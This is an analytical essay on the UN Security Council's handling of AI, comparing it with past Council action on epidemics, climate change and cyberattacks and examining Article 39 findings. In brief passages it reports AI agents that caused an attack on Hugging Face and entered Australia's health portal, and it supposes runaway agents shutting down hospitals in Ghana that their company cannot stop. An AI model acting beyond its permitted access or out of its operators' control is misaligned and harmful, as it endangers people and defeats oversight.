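Greece had chosen the subject well, because children in armed conflict have been on the Council's agenda for decades and no government wants to vote against protecting them. The United States had also raised a related subject in March, when Melania Trump, the first lady, chaired the meeting on children, technology and education (Grèce Hebdo published Greece's message about it). Balta assured members that the resolution did not aim to regulate technical aspects of online content. China wanted the work to respect states' sovereignty and stay within the existing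 budget, while Denmark wanted stronger rules for large technology companies.

### The informal expert group

In October 2026 Greece and Latvia, together with eight other Council members, announced an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. According to El Balad, the group is meant to examine how technological change affects security and to share expertise on the subject. In March, Security Council Report had recommended a group with the same name.

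A few interested members can start such a group without a vote or a Council text, so neither a veto nor an elected member's objection can stop them. Britain started one on the protection of civilians in 2009, and Germany and others started one on climate and security in 2020. The group has no power over anyone. Attendance is voluntary, and nothing said there commits the Council.

The British group is a good example of what these groups can achieve. It meets mainly before the Council renews the mandate of a peace mission. UN officials describe the dangers to civilians in the country concerned and take questions from the diplomats who will negotiate the mandate. The negotiations are held separately, but the diplomats go into them better informed. Security Council Report thinks this has helped the Council deal with the protection of civilians more systematically.

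It proposed that the technology group work the same way, and also meet after serious incidents and look ahead at technologies the Council has hardly discussed, such as quantum computing. It suggested that the UN's disarmament office coordinate the meetings. It is unclear how much of this plan the founders have adopted.

It is also unclear which members joined. El Balad names only Greece and Latvia, which leaves eight participants unnamed and five Council members outside the group. Denmark and France probably joined, since they issued a joint statement with Greece and Slovenia on 31 December 2025 urging Council members and others to work together to anticipate and address the risks of AI. Russia and the United States have the clearest reasons to stay out, given their positions on the Council's role.

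The co-sponsors of resolution 2832 include exactly ten Council members: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, France, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Panama and the United Kingdom. China, Pakistan, Russia, Somalia and the United States voted for the resolution but did not co-sponsor it. The expert group may consist of the same ten, but the matching number could be a coincidence.

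The first session was due in November, during Latvia's presidency, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*, but there is no clear public confirmation that it took place.

The Abyei mission shows how the group could be useful. In December 2025, drones hit a UN logistics base in Kadugli, Sudan, and killed six Bangladeshi peacekeepers from the mission. Before members renewed the mission's mandate, the group could have invited specialists to explain how to protect a base from such attacks and what that costs. Members could act on that advice without agreeing on anything about AI governance.

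The group is the closest thing so far to the working group that Yi Zeng suggested to the Council in 2023. But the "experts" in such groups are mostly the diplomats who handle a subject at each country's mission to the UN, and they invite outside specialists when needed. The new group also deals with technology in general and belongs to its participants, not to the Council.

It will lose one of its founders at the end of the year, when Greece's term on the Council ends. Latvia may then need a new partner from among the five members that join in January. Austria would be an obvious choice because it has already shown an interest in how the Council could use AI.

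### The Council does not mean to write the rules

Presenting Latvia's programme for November, Ambassador Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes said that technology and its effects on peace and security would stay on the Council's agenda. She added that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI, which remained a task for the General Assembly, Yeni Şafak reports.

Her remark does not bind the other members, but it matters because Latvia is among the governments that most want the Council to deal with AI. If even Latvia leaves the rules to the Assembly, nobody is likely to propose a binding text on AI soon. The remark also addresses the complaint of Brazil and others that fifteen states should not write rules for everyone, and it may have made it easier for hesitant members to join the expert group.

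Greece has similarly lowered its aims since Mitsotakis urged the Council in 2025 to govern AI. Its presidency a year later produced a discussion group and a resolution on children, which are both useful but do not govern AI.

### Why is there so little?

The simplest explanation is that most presidencies, including Britain's in 2023, did not ask for a text. A government holds the chair for one month, and a debate with famous speakers is much easier to organise than weeks of negotiation. It also attracts more attention than a cautious statement would.

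Presidencies that do ask for a text on technology usually get one. India got its statement on peacekeeping technology in August 2021, Switzerland its statement on science, and Greece its resolution. The exception is Estonia, which approached other members one by one with a draft presidential statement after its June 2021 debate on cybersecurity, then gave up. Most members supported its aims, but they disagreed over how to describe the role of international law in cyberspace, and some feared that a Council text would interfere with talks in the General Assembly.

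Governments choose subjects on which they expect to succeed, so three successes out of four do not prove that a text on AI would pass. Estonia's experience also shows how division among members can prevent a text without anyone vetoing a draft or even refusing it in public. A presidency that expects the same response on AI may decide not to try, but that decision would be a result of the division and not a separate cause.

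Doubts about the Council's competence explain less. Egypt said in the 2024 debate on cyberspace that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body". That is a reason not to impose rules on all states, but a much weaker reason to oppose a statement affirming that existing law applies to military AI, or a request for a yearly report from the Secretary-General, because neither would create new law.

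The General Assembly's members have had trouble agreeing on this subject too. A draft of the Pact for the Future, which states adopted at a UN summit in September 2024, contained a specific action on the misuse of digital technologies, including work to identify and address the risks of military AI. Negotiators removed that action before the summit, even though every UN member, not just the Council's fifteen, had a say in the Pact. Disagreement about AI itself therefore explains the difficulty better than objections to the Council's competence do, and some governments probably raise those objections because they don't want the rules in any forum.

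The Council was also slow to adopt a resolution on small arms, such as rifles and pistols. It held its first debate on them as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted its first resolution on them fourteen years later, in 2013. Three years without a resolution on AI is not long by comparison. But the Council adopted six presidential statements on small arms between 1999 and 2007, and it has yet to adopt one on AI.

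Small arms also got their own agenda item at that first debate. AI has none, and no resolution requires the Secretary-General to report on it regularly. Security Council Report considers this one reason the Council's work on technology is so sporadic. A regular report would give members a fixed date to discuss AI and a document to respond to, so whether they discuss it would no longer depend on which government holds the presidency. The briefings Slovenia requested in 2025 would have served much the same purpose.

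## How did climate change, epidemics and cyberattacks fare in the Council?

Some governments have brought AI to the Council while others objected that it belonged elsewhere. Members had much the same argument about HIV/AIDS in 2000, climate change from 2007 and cyberattacks from 2020. They unanimously adopted resolutions on three diseases. They agreed on a cautious statement about climate change in 2011, but Russia vetoed a draft resolution on it in 2021. They appear not to have adopted any text specifically on cybersecurity.

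### HIV/AIDS: a resolution about peacekeepers

The United States used its presidency in January 2000 to hold a debate on AIDS in Africa. On 17 July that year, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1308, a US-drafted text and its first resolution on a health issue, according to a United Nations (2000) press release.

Peter Piot, the head of the UN's AIDS programme, said that day that curbing the epidemic in Africa alone would cost $3 billion. Namibia and Tunisia wanted affordable drugs for poor countries. The Council took on only a small part of the problem. It urged states to consider voluntary testing and counselling for the soldiers they send on peacekeeping missions, and asked the Secretary-General to improve training on prevention. Because the Council itself sends peacekeepers abroad, it was hard to argue that their health fell outside its remit.

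Supporters of the AIDS resolution admitted that other bodies should lead. Namibia said AIDS did not fall directly under the Council's purview, Britain said the Council was not primarily responsible for tackling it, and Ukraine wanted the General Assembly to play the central role. The Council also worded the resolution carefully, saying that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security", without calling it a threat to peace.

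### Ebola: three presidents ask for help

By September 2014, Ebola cases in West Africa were doubling every three weeks. The presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had written to the Secretary-General on 29 August to ask for a coordinated international response. They also wanted support for their economies, which trade and travel restrictions had damaged.

The Council met on the Ebola outbreak on 18 September 2014. Jackson Niamah, who worked at a Médecins Sans Frontières treatment centre in Liberia, told members by video that people were sitting at the gates and begging for their lives. The same afternoon the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, determining that the outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". The American delegate said 130 countries had co-sponsored the text, more than any before it. Global Observatory, a website of the International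 Peace Institute, puts the number at 134 and adds that the Council had never before called a health issue such a threat.

A finding in these words can allow the Council to impose sanctions and other binding measures, but it ordered none. It encouraged the three governments to speed up diagnosis and isolation, called on other countries to lift border restrictions and send field hospitals and staff, and urged everyone to follow the advice of the World Health Organization (WHO). In the resolution, the Council "decides" only to "remain seized of the matter", the usual phrase for keeping a subject under consideration. The full text is in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014).

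Governments were ready to act on these requests. Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) says that the UN had peacekeepers in Liberia who could help with transport, and that the United States largely coordinated the effort to contain the outbreak and worked well with China. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, announced a UN emergency health mission at the same meeting. The resolution added urgency, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the other help.

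The Council was more cautious about a later Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Pavone (2021) notes in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* that in resolution 2439 of 2018 the Council treated the armed conflict there, not the disease, as the threat to peace.

### COVID-19: three months of argument about blame

António Guterres called for a global ceasefire on 23 March 2020, so that countries at war could deal with the pandemic. By early April, armed groups in almost a dozen countries had responded positively. The Council did not support his appeal until 1 July, about sixteen weeks after the WHO had declared a pandemic.

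None of the fifteen members opposed the idea of a ceasefire. According to Crisis Group, the United States wanted the resolution to refer to the "Wuhan virus" and would not accept any mention of the WHO, whose funding Donald Trump had suspended. China wanted to avoid criticism of how it had handled the outbreak, and saw a chance to embarrass the United States over the WHO. American and Chinese diplomats in New York were ready to compromise in May, but Washington rejected the deal. Some members wanted a vote anyway to see whether either country would use its veto, but France and Tunisia, which led the negotiations, declined to call one.

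They eventually found wording that did not name the WHO, and all fifteen members voted for resolution 2532. The Council demanded an immediate end to fighting in all the conflicts on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Underlines Support for Secretary-General's Global Ceasefire Appeal, Fight against COVID-19* (2020). It exempted military operations against ISIL, Al-Qaida and other groups it had listed as terrorist. Russia, Britain and the United States had made clear they would not sign a text that limited such operations.

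The delay mattered because many groups that had welcomed Guterres's appeal resumed fighting during the negotiations. A month after the vote, Crisis Group found that the resolution's practical effects had been "all but nil". Only one armed group, Colombia's National Liberation Army, had cited it when offering a truce, which the Colombian government refused.

Pavone calls the resolution a missed opportunity, partly because the Council said only that the pandemic "is likely to endanger" peace and security, after calling Ebola a threat. Stronger wording would probably have changed little. The Ebola resolution used it but didn't order anyone to act, and most armed groups ignored the Council's unanimous demand for a ceasefire in 2020. The Ebola resolution was more useful because it came while governments were sending doctors, money and aircraft.

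He also argues that the sponsors could have kept a mention of the WHO against American wishes, because a veto applies only to binding decisions. This is doubtful, because only procedural votes are exempt from the veto. In 2021 a veto defeated a climate draft that mainly asked the Secretary-General for reports and better planning.

### Climate change: from a first debate to a veto

Britain called the Council's first debate on climate change, on 17 April 2007, and later its first meeting on AI. Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, chaired the climate debate and said climate change was about "our collective security in a fragile and increasingly interdependent world". More than 50 delegations spoke. Many developing countries said the subject did not belong in the Council, which adopted no text.

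Germany tried again during its presidency in July 2011, and this time the Council agreed on a presidential statement, S/PRST/2011/15. Marcus Stephen, the president of Nauru, spoke for Pacific island states that might lose their territory to the sea. He asked the Council to formally recognise climate change as a threat to international peace and security and to request a special representative on the subject. The members did neither, but they expressed concern that the possible effects of climate change "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats" (United Nations, *Security Council, in Statement, Says 'Contextual Information' on Possible Security Implications*, 2011).

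The statement did make one practical request, that the Secretary-General's reports include information on climate change where it drives a conflict or makes the Council's mandates harder to carry out. Negotiators cut a similar passage from the 2024 statement on science, so the Council agreed to more regular information about climate change than it later did about new technology. But the reports apparently did not satisfy supporters, since Britain was still calling for more frequent ones ten years after the climate statement.

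In July 2020 Germany dropped plans for a climate resolution after the Trump administration promised to veto it. Ireland and Niger then spent months in 2021 negotiating a draft (S/2021/990) with the Biden administration's support. They wanted the Secretary-General to make climate risks a central part of the UN's conflict prevention strategies. He would also have reported within two years on how climate change affected situations on the Council's agenda, according to The New Arab's *Russia vetoes UN resolution on climate change as global security threat*. One diplomat told the outlet that the text "was not radical".

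On 13 December 2021, twelve members voted for the draft. Russia vetoed it, India also voted against it and China abstained. The draft had 113 co-sponsors, more than half of the UN's members. Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, answered that the sponsors had not mentioned the 80 states that did not support it.

He objected to a new area of Council work based on a "generic, automatic connection" between climate change and security, as The Independent's *Russia vetoes first-of-its-kind UN resolution linking climate change with security* reports. Russia proposed an alternative text on the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. China also preferred that the Council continue to deal with climate change country by country. In a 2017 resolution, for example, the Council had recognised that climate change was affecting stability in the Lake Chad basin.

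China came close to voting No. It had joined Russia and India in formally objecting to holding the vote. According to Crisis Group, other members, apparently including the United States, warned China that a negative vote could damage its image in climate diplomacy. Such pressure can turn a veto into an abstention when a government cares about its reputation on the subject, but it did not work on Russia.

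SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, called the veto predictable and said the draft was mainly symbolic, meant to place climate change firmly on the Council's agenda. The vote made Russia block the text in public. But Kenya, which voted for the draft, had declined to co-sponsor it because, according to the UN's summary, it saw "profound risks" in passing such a text without broad agreement.

### Is the Council taking over the General Assembly's work?

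Opponents of the climate texts made two objections that governments now make about AI. One is that the Council encroaches on other bodies. Pakistan made this objection in 2007 on behalf of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007). Pakistan said the Charter gives economic and social questions to the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, and that the Security Council infringes on those bodies, and on the rights of states without a seat on it, when it takes up such questions. China added that the Council lacked the professional competence to handle climate change.

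The other objection is that "securitisation", or treating a subject mainly as a security threat, can change who has to act. In UN climate talks, rich countries have a duty to cut emissions and help pay for the damage because they caused most of the warming, whereas Council members tend to look at poor countries where drought may contribute to fighting. China feared that the 2021 draft would give developed countries "new excuses" to avoid their responsibilities, in the words of the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*. India wanted $1 trillion in climate finance and said the draft would give responsibility to a body that does not work by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries.

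Supporters answered that the Council did not want to run climate policy. Beckett said in 2007 that it was not trying to pre-empt anyone else. In 2021 the United States argued that only the Council could make sure peacekeeping missions took climate risks into account. The most persuasive reply came in 2007 from Papua New Guinea, which said on behalf of the Pacific Islands Forum that climate change was no less threatening to small islands than guns and bombs were to large nations. The Forum did not expect the Council to join emissions negotiations, but wanted it to keep climate change under review and examine what happens to a state's sovereignty and rights when its land disappears.

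The objection that the Council is encroaching on other UN bodies, like Egypt's objection on cyberspace, is stronger against binding rules than against reports, and governments apply it selectively. Public health already had its own UN agency, yet Russia and China voted for the resolution on Ebola. In 2011 they accepted a statement on climate change in which the Council expressly recognised the responsibilities of the General Assembly and the climate convention. Sponsors of a text on AI would give up little by including a similar paragraph.

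Concerns about securitisation are harder to address by adding a paragraph to a resolution, because they are about what governments will pay attention to. Kenya said in 2021 that some of the draft's strongest supporters had just helped to weaken commitments to developing countries at the climate summit in Glasgow. Brazil raised a similar concern at the first AI meeting when it warned that the Council might "overly securitize" the subject. Developing countries feared that treating climate change as a security issue would distract from money they were owed, and they have reason to fear that treating AI as one will be used to justify keeping chips and models from them.

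Discussing a development question as a security matter does not always harm it. Small island states wanted the Council's attention for their own reasons, and in 2025 Kenya itself used security as an argument for closing the gap in access to AI. The objection is best used to test individual drafts. If a text bars poorer countries from having certain systems and offers them nothing else, they are right to oppose it.

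### Cyberattacks: two debates and no text

Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, brought cybersecurity to the Council during its 2020–2021 term. In March 2020 it joined Britain and the United States in raising a cyberattack on Georgia. According to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cyber stability and international security*, this was the first time the Council had formally discussed a specific cyber operation.

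The Council held its first formal meeting on cybersecurity as a separate subject on 29 June 2021, by video, with the Estonian prime minister, Kaja Kallas, in the chair. Estonia's *Concept note UNSC open debate on cybersecurity 29.06.2021* (2021) presented this as a normal step, listing climate change, pandemics, famine, organised crime and piracy among the newer dangers the Council had already discussed.

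The permanent members disagreed about what rules were needed. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, wanted states to follow the existing framework, while Russia's delegate called for a new treaty, according to Rater's *U.S., Russia at Odds as UN Council Confronts Threat of Cyberattacks* (2021). Estonia later dropped its draft presidential statement, partly because of a similar disagreement about international law.

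South Korea held the second formal debate on 20 June 2024, and almost 70 speakers took part. Its foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, had three proposals:

- The Council could request a regular report on how cyber threats affect peace and security.
- It could take these threats into account in its work on other subjects, such as sanctions and terrorism.
- It could hold meetings on malicious cyber activities and use the tools it already has to hold those responsible to account.

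Cho's best example was North Korea. UN experts had reported that illicit cyber activities fund 40 per cent of the country's weapons of mass destruction programmes, and had investigated some 60 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies. The Council had imposed sanctions on those programmes, so the thefts clearly fell within its remit. But in March 2024, a few months before South Korea asked for more information on cyber threats, Russia had vetoed the renewal of the experts' mandate, which removed one of the Council's best sources.

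Russia said in the 2024 debate that members did not agree on which uses of digital technology could directly threaten peace, and that moving the subject to the Council shut out every state without a seat. According to the United Nations' *Digital Breakthroughs Must Serve Betterment of People, Planet, Speakers Tell Security Council*, Austria replied that the Council deals with the behaviour of states, which includes cyber operations. This is a good answer because many cyberattacks do come from states, but it raises the question of which state was responsible for each attack.

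Stéphane Duguin heads the CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss organisation that helps victims of cyberattacks. He told the Council that there "cannot be de-escalation without attribution", meaning that governments must identify an attacker before they can respond properly. In the same debate, the United States accused Russia of targeting political parties in other countries, and Russia complained that the West blamed "inconvenient countries". To act, the Council would need either evidence that both countries accepted or a text that did not name an attacker.

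Duguin also warned that if criminals automated every stage of an attack with AI, one of them could "willingly or accidentally trigger an autonomous cyberattack", according to the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). The attack on Hugging Face two years later was partly an accident of this kind, though the agents belonged to OpenAI, not criminals.

Security Council Report's *Cybersecurity* (2024) noted before the 2024 debate that nobody expected it to produce a text. The Council appears to have adopted no text on cybersecurity itself since then, and resolution 2832, on children, comes closest. The General Assembly adopted a treaty on cybercrime in December 2024 and agreed on a permanent forum for digital security. Governments that prefer the Assembly can therefore cite these results in addition to their arguments of principle.

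### What separated success from failure?

Four factors seem to have helped: an acute crisis in a known place, no permanent member to blame, a limited request, and affected states that asked for help. The table compares the cases and adds AI. Its entries are judgements, and six cases are too few to show how much each factor matters.

| Case | Acute crisis in a known place? | No permanent member blamed? | Limited request? | Did affected states ask? | Result |
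|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS, 2000 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous resolution |
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous resolution |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Acute, but worldwide | No | Yes | Not as a group | Unanimous resolution after a long delay |
| Climate change, 2011 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Presidential statement |
| Climate change, 2021 | No | No | Mostly | Yes | Veto |
| Cyberattacks, 2021 and 2024 | Partly | No | Mostly | Some did | No text |
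| AI, up to December 2026 | Partly | No | Depends on the draft | Hardly | No text |

Ebola had all four advantages. The absence of blame may have mattered most, because members adopted both blame-free resolutions without a long public quarrel. But members can still agree when blame is an issue. In the COVID-19 resolution, they left out the words that offended either side. In the 2011 climate statement, they referred to countries' different responsibilities in language they had already accepted in the climate convention.

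Keeping a draft modest helps less than sponsors tend to hope. The 2021 climate draft would have produced a report and some changes to the UN's planning, and Russia still vetoed it. Niger's ambassador asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not on climate change. One answer is that the COVID-19 resolution, 2532, was about stopping wars during a particular emergency. The HIV/AIDS resolution was about peacekeepers, and the Ebola resolution was about a single outbreak. Ireland and Niger, by contrast, wanted to make a general subject, climate change, a lasting part of the Council's work, and Nebenzia said openly that he opposed this.

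Russia may object to a regular report on AI for the same reason. A single report on one incident or on AI in one war would be easier to accept but less useful.

The US position can also change with the administration. The United States threatened to veto Germany's climate text in 2020 but voted for a similar one seventeen months later. A similar change could help texts on AI, but probably not before January 2029, when the current presidential term ends.

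### How does AI compare?

AI does best on the first factor, and only since the summer of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face was acute, but it lasted five days and nobody is reported to have died. An epidemic gets visibly worse every week until someone stops it, which puts pressure on diplomats to finish a text. The attack had been over for two months when the Council met on frontier AI in September. The use of AI in war is easier to tie to a particular place, but it's hard to tell how much of the harm in Gaza or Ukraine is due to AI.

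No government seems to have written to the UN about an AI incident as the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone did about Ebola. Australia publicly criticised OpenAI for telling it so late about the agent in its health data portal, but it isn't reported to have asked the Council for anything. It had little reason to, because it needed prompt information from one American company and could ask the company or the US government directly, whereas Liberia needed field hospitals, which many countries could send. Many of the developing countries that spoke in 2025 saw a lack of access to AI as the problem and wanted more.

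Sponsors control only the third factor. They could follow the example of the HIV/AIDS resolution and focus on how AI affects peacekeeping, for example by helping armed groups find peacekeepers' convoys or by spreading false stories about them. Members would find it hard to say that this belonged to the General Assembly alone, though Russia has argued that even peacekeeping technology should go to the Assembly's own committee. A text that limited what companies may build would not have this advantage.

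AI does worst on blame, where the comparison with the earlier cases does not hold. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In 2020 the United States and China argued for three months over a text that required nothing of them at home. For a text on frontier AI to work, both governments would have to make companies in their own countries comply, and either government could veto it.

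Climate change is the closest parallel, because permanent members are also among the largest emitters. But the 2021 draft would not have limited emissions. The Council has discussed the effects of climate change on fragile countries and left the causes to other negotiations. It could do the same with AI by helping states prepare for attacks by runaway agents, which would be useful but would not make the agents safer.

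Every country emits greenhouse gases, and a new virus can appear almost anywhere, but most frontier AI comes from a few companies in the United States and China. This concentration also has an advantage, because an agreement between the two governments could cover most frontier development. They wouldn't need the Council for that, although a resolution could later extend their agreement to other countries. Open models weaken this advantage because people can run them without the developer.

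AI also lacks an equivalent of the WHO. In 2014 the Council could urge states to follow recommendations the WHO had issued under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on outbreaks, so members didn't have to decide how to isolate patients. The UN's scientific panel on AI can assess evidence, but it has no power to declare an emergency or tell governments what to do in one. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital computers, the Council would first have to work out whose advice to endorse.

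Ebola also differed from AI in that no government wanted to keep the virus or feared that a rival would get more of it. Governments do want AI, including for their armed forces, just as many want tools for cyberattacks. Cybersecurity is therefore probably a better guide to AI than any of the epidemics, and it is the subject on which the Council has achieved least.

An AI emergency could still resemble Ebola in some respects. Suppose an American company's AI agents shut down hospitals across Ghana and the company cannot stop them. Ghana's president writes to the Council and asks for engineers, spare equipment and access to the company's records. The United States might support a resolution that called on all states to help and did not discuss who was at fault. If the sponsors added a requirement that every developer submit its models to international tests, they would be in the same position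 as Ireland and Niger in 2021.

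## Could the Council lawfully declare AI a threat to the peace?

The Council could lawfully find that some uses of AI threaten the peace. Its findings on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction already cover a terrorist who uses AI to seek a biological weapon. It would have a much weaker legal case for declaring the whole technology, or the race to build it, a threat. Courts rarely review such findings, so in practice the permanent members' votes matter more than the legal limits.

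### The three findings in Article 39

The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* explains that the Council must make a finding about the danger before it can adopt enforcement measures, such as sanctions or military action. Article 39 of the Charter lists three possible findings: "any threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". Any of them lets the Council use all its Chapter VII powers, so it doesn't need to make the gravest finding to impose sanctions.

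Acts of aggression, breaches of the peace and threats to the peace differ in severity and timing, according to *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations* (de Souza Dias, 2021), a legal study of cyberattacks for the UN's disarmament research institute. An act of aggression is usually a serious use of armed force by one state against another. A breach of the peace means that peaceful relations have already broken down. The Council has found one only in armed confrontations, such as the Falklands conflict of 1982 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. A threat to the peace, the Council's usual finding, means that peaceful relations may still break down.

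The Charter does not define "threat to the peace", "breach of the peace" or "act of aggression". At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Bolivia and the Philippines wanted a list of acts that would count as aggression. The drafting committee refused, partly because it expected methods of warfare to keep changing and thought an aggressor would exploit whatever the list left out. The same reasoning applies to AI, which nobody could have listed in 1945.

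Al-Jbori (2026), in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*, argues that this flexibility now causes strain because what counts as a threat has come to depend on the interests of the five states with a veto. This is partly right, since a permanent member can block a finding but needs eight other votes to make one.

### How the meaning of "threat" widened

The Charter's drafters were mainly thinking of one state attacking another, but the Council was applying the term "threat to the peace" more broadly long before it discussed AI. In 1966 it found such a threat in Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority had seized power, and in December 1992 it found one in the scale of human suffering in Somalia.

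On 31 January 1992 the Council held its first summit of members' leaders, chaired by the British prime minister, John Major. Their statement (S/23500) described instability with economic, social, humanitarian or ecological causes as a threat to peace and security, along with the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The statement imposed no duties, but all fifteen members had accepted that a threat to the peace can have non-military causes.

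The Council later made similar findings in binding resolutions. In resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace. In resolution 1540 of 2004, it did the same for the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Neither finding was limited to a particular country or had an end date, and the same would be true of a general finding on AI.

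De Souza Dias also lists piracy, small arms trafficking, food crises, drug trafficking, Ebola and HIV among the threats the Council has recognised. However, the Council made no such finding on HIV, and its text on drug trafficking was a presidential statement. These two examples are therefore weaker precedents for sanctions over AI than the list suggests.

### What limits the Council?

The best-known ruling on these limits came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Council set up under Chapter VII in 1993. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial there, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The trial judges declined to consider the question, but the appeal judges took it up and upheld the tribunal's creation in the *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995).

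The appeal judges held that the Council has a "very wide discretion" under Article 39 but is still bound by law, because a treaty created it and gave it specific powers. They thought aggression lends itself to a legal definition, while a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept", but a finding of such a threat must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles.

The judges did not work out where this limit lies, because a war was under way in the former Yugoslavia and Tadić had stopped disputing that it threatened the peace. The decision is therefore good authority that limits exist, but it is little help in assessing an AI danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

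Article 24 of the UN Charter requires the Council to respect the UN's purposes and principles. The first purpose, in Article 1, includes collective measures for the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace". The word "prevention" supports acting before a disaster. The principles, in Article 2, include the sovereign equality of states and good faith.

Suppose the Council found that a small country's plan to build its own AI industry threatened the peace, when Council members' real aim was to protect their own countries' companies. That finding would be hard to reconcile with either principle, but the small country would have trouble getting a court to rule on it. The International Court of Justice stated in 1971 that it has no general power to review the decisions of other UN bodies. The ICTY judges pointed out that a court can still examine a resolution when a case properly before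 it depends on that resolution, but that the wider the Council's discretion, the less there is for a court to review.

Libya sued Britain and the United States at the International Court of Justice in a dispute over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. While the case was pending, in March 1992, the Council found that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism by concrete actions, and to respond fully to requests over the bombing, was a threat to the peace. The Court refused to order interim protection that April and accepted jurisdiction in 1998, but the parties ended the case in 2003 before the Court ruled on the merits.

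Libya got more help from other governments. In 1998 African leaders announced that their countries would stop observing parts of the sanctions, and the following year Libya handed over two suspects for trial in the Netherlands. States that think a finding is unlawful can put pressure on the Council by refusing to apply the sanctions, though they risk breaching their duty to carry out its decisions.

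### A political judgement or a legal test?

Lawyers disagree about how far Article 39 legally limits the Council. Hans Kelsen, an Austrian-born jurist who wrote an early commentary on the Charter, thought that the Council alone decides what counts as a threat. Judge Li Haopei took a similar view in a separate opinion in the ICTY's Tadić case. He wrote that the question was political, that judges were "really ignorant" of such matters and that their review was "imprudent and worthless".

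The wording of Article 1 gives this side some support. The phrase "justice and international law" appears in the passage on settling disputes peacefully, but not in the passage on collective measures against threats. One can read this as a deliberate choice to let the Council stop a war first and leave questions of legal right for later.

The opposing view is that Article 39 does not allow the Council to call just anything a threat to the peace. If the votes of nine members were enough to make something a threat, the drafters would have had little reason to require a finding. De Souza Dias accepts that the Council has wide discretion, but concludes from its practice that the text of Article 39 and other parts of the Charter limit that discretion. On this view, a lawyer can ask whether the alleged facts exist, whether they could plausibly endanger peace between states, and whether the Council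 is pursuing a Charter purpose.

The second view is more convincing as law, since the duty in Article 24 would otherwise mean very little. But the first better describes how the Council works, since diplomats make the finding and usually no judge reviews it. Security Council Report calls these determinations "fundamentally political rather than strictly legal". For most real wars, the two views lead to the same answer. The difference would matter more for AI, because members would be judging a danger that is partly predicted.

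### Applying the test to AI

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* names five gaps in the Council's handling of AI, one of which is that the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". Writing on cyberattacks is the closest guide. De Souza Dias concludes from the Council's practice that even an unconventional threat needs at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violent confrontation or material harm to people, objects or the environment.

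This test is the same whatever technology is involved. The Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses, as the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Council therefore needs no special power over AI, but it can't find a threat to the peace simply because a danger involves AI.

Members' speeches don't amount to a finding that AI is a threat to the peace. Security Council Report saw broad agreement among members in 2025 that AI could threaten international peace and security "if misused". That condition matters because it ties the threat to how AI is used. When the Council acted on biological weapons, it likewise treated their spread, rather than biology itself, as the threat. A finding about particular uses of AI would follow that example.

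### A terrorist group seeks a biological weapon

Suppose a terrorist group with a small laboratory uses an AI model to help develop a biological weapon. The Council would have little difficulty finding a threat to the peace, because its findings on terrorism and on the spread of biological weapons both apply. It could act before the group had a working weapon, since prevention is one of the Charter's purposes. The Council would have reason to act urgently because the AI supplies expertise the group lacks, but its legal finding would be the same if the group had hired a scientist.

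The main argument against a finding would be about evidence. A record of someone asking a model about pathogens does not show that the person has the materials, skill or intention to make a weapon. Much of the evidence would probably come from intelligence agencies, which may be unwilling to share it or may be wrong. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, but inspectors found none after the invasion.

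The Council would also have to decide whose conduct to call a threat to the peace. It could easily defend a finding about this group's weapons programme, but a finding about any company offering a capable model would cover researchers and firms with no connection to the group. That broader finding would need much better evidence that the model had been decisive to the programme.

### A state attacks another's power grid

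Hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and again a year later. If a government used AI to find weaknesses in a neighbour's power grid and attack hundreds of substations at once, people in hospitals and unheated homes could die, and the neighbour might retaliate. Such an attack would easily qualify as a threat to the peace.

The Council could also go further than finding a threat to the peace. De Souza Dias thinks it could find a breach of the peace when a cyber operation has led to a breakdown of peaceful relations. She adds that an operation that destroys or shuts down a power plant, with effects like those of a military weapon, may well qualify as an act of aggression. If the victim finds the malicious software before it causes a blackout, a threat to the peace would be the more fitting finding.

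The best argument against calling the attack aggression is that the attacker is hard to identify. Hackers can route an operation through other countries, and even a known group may not be acting for a government. To hold a state responsible for a private group's operation, lawyers generally have to show that the state had effective control over it. AI could make this harder if an agent chose the targets and left no written orders.

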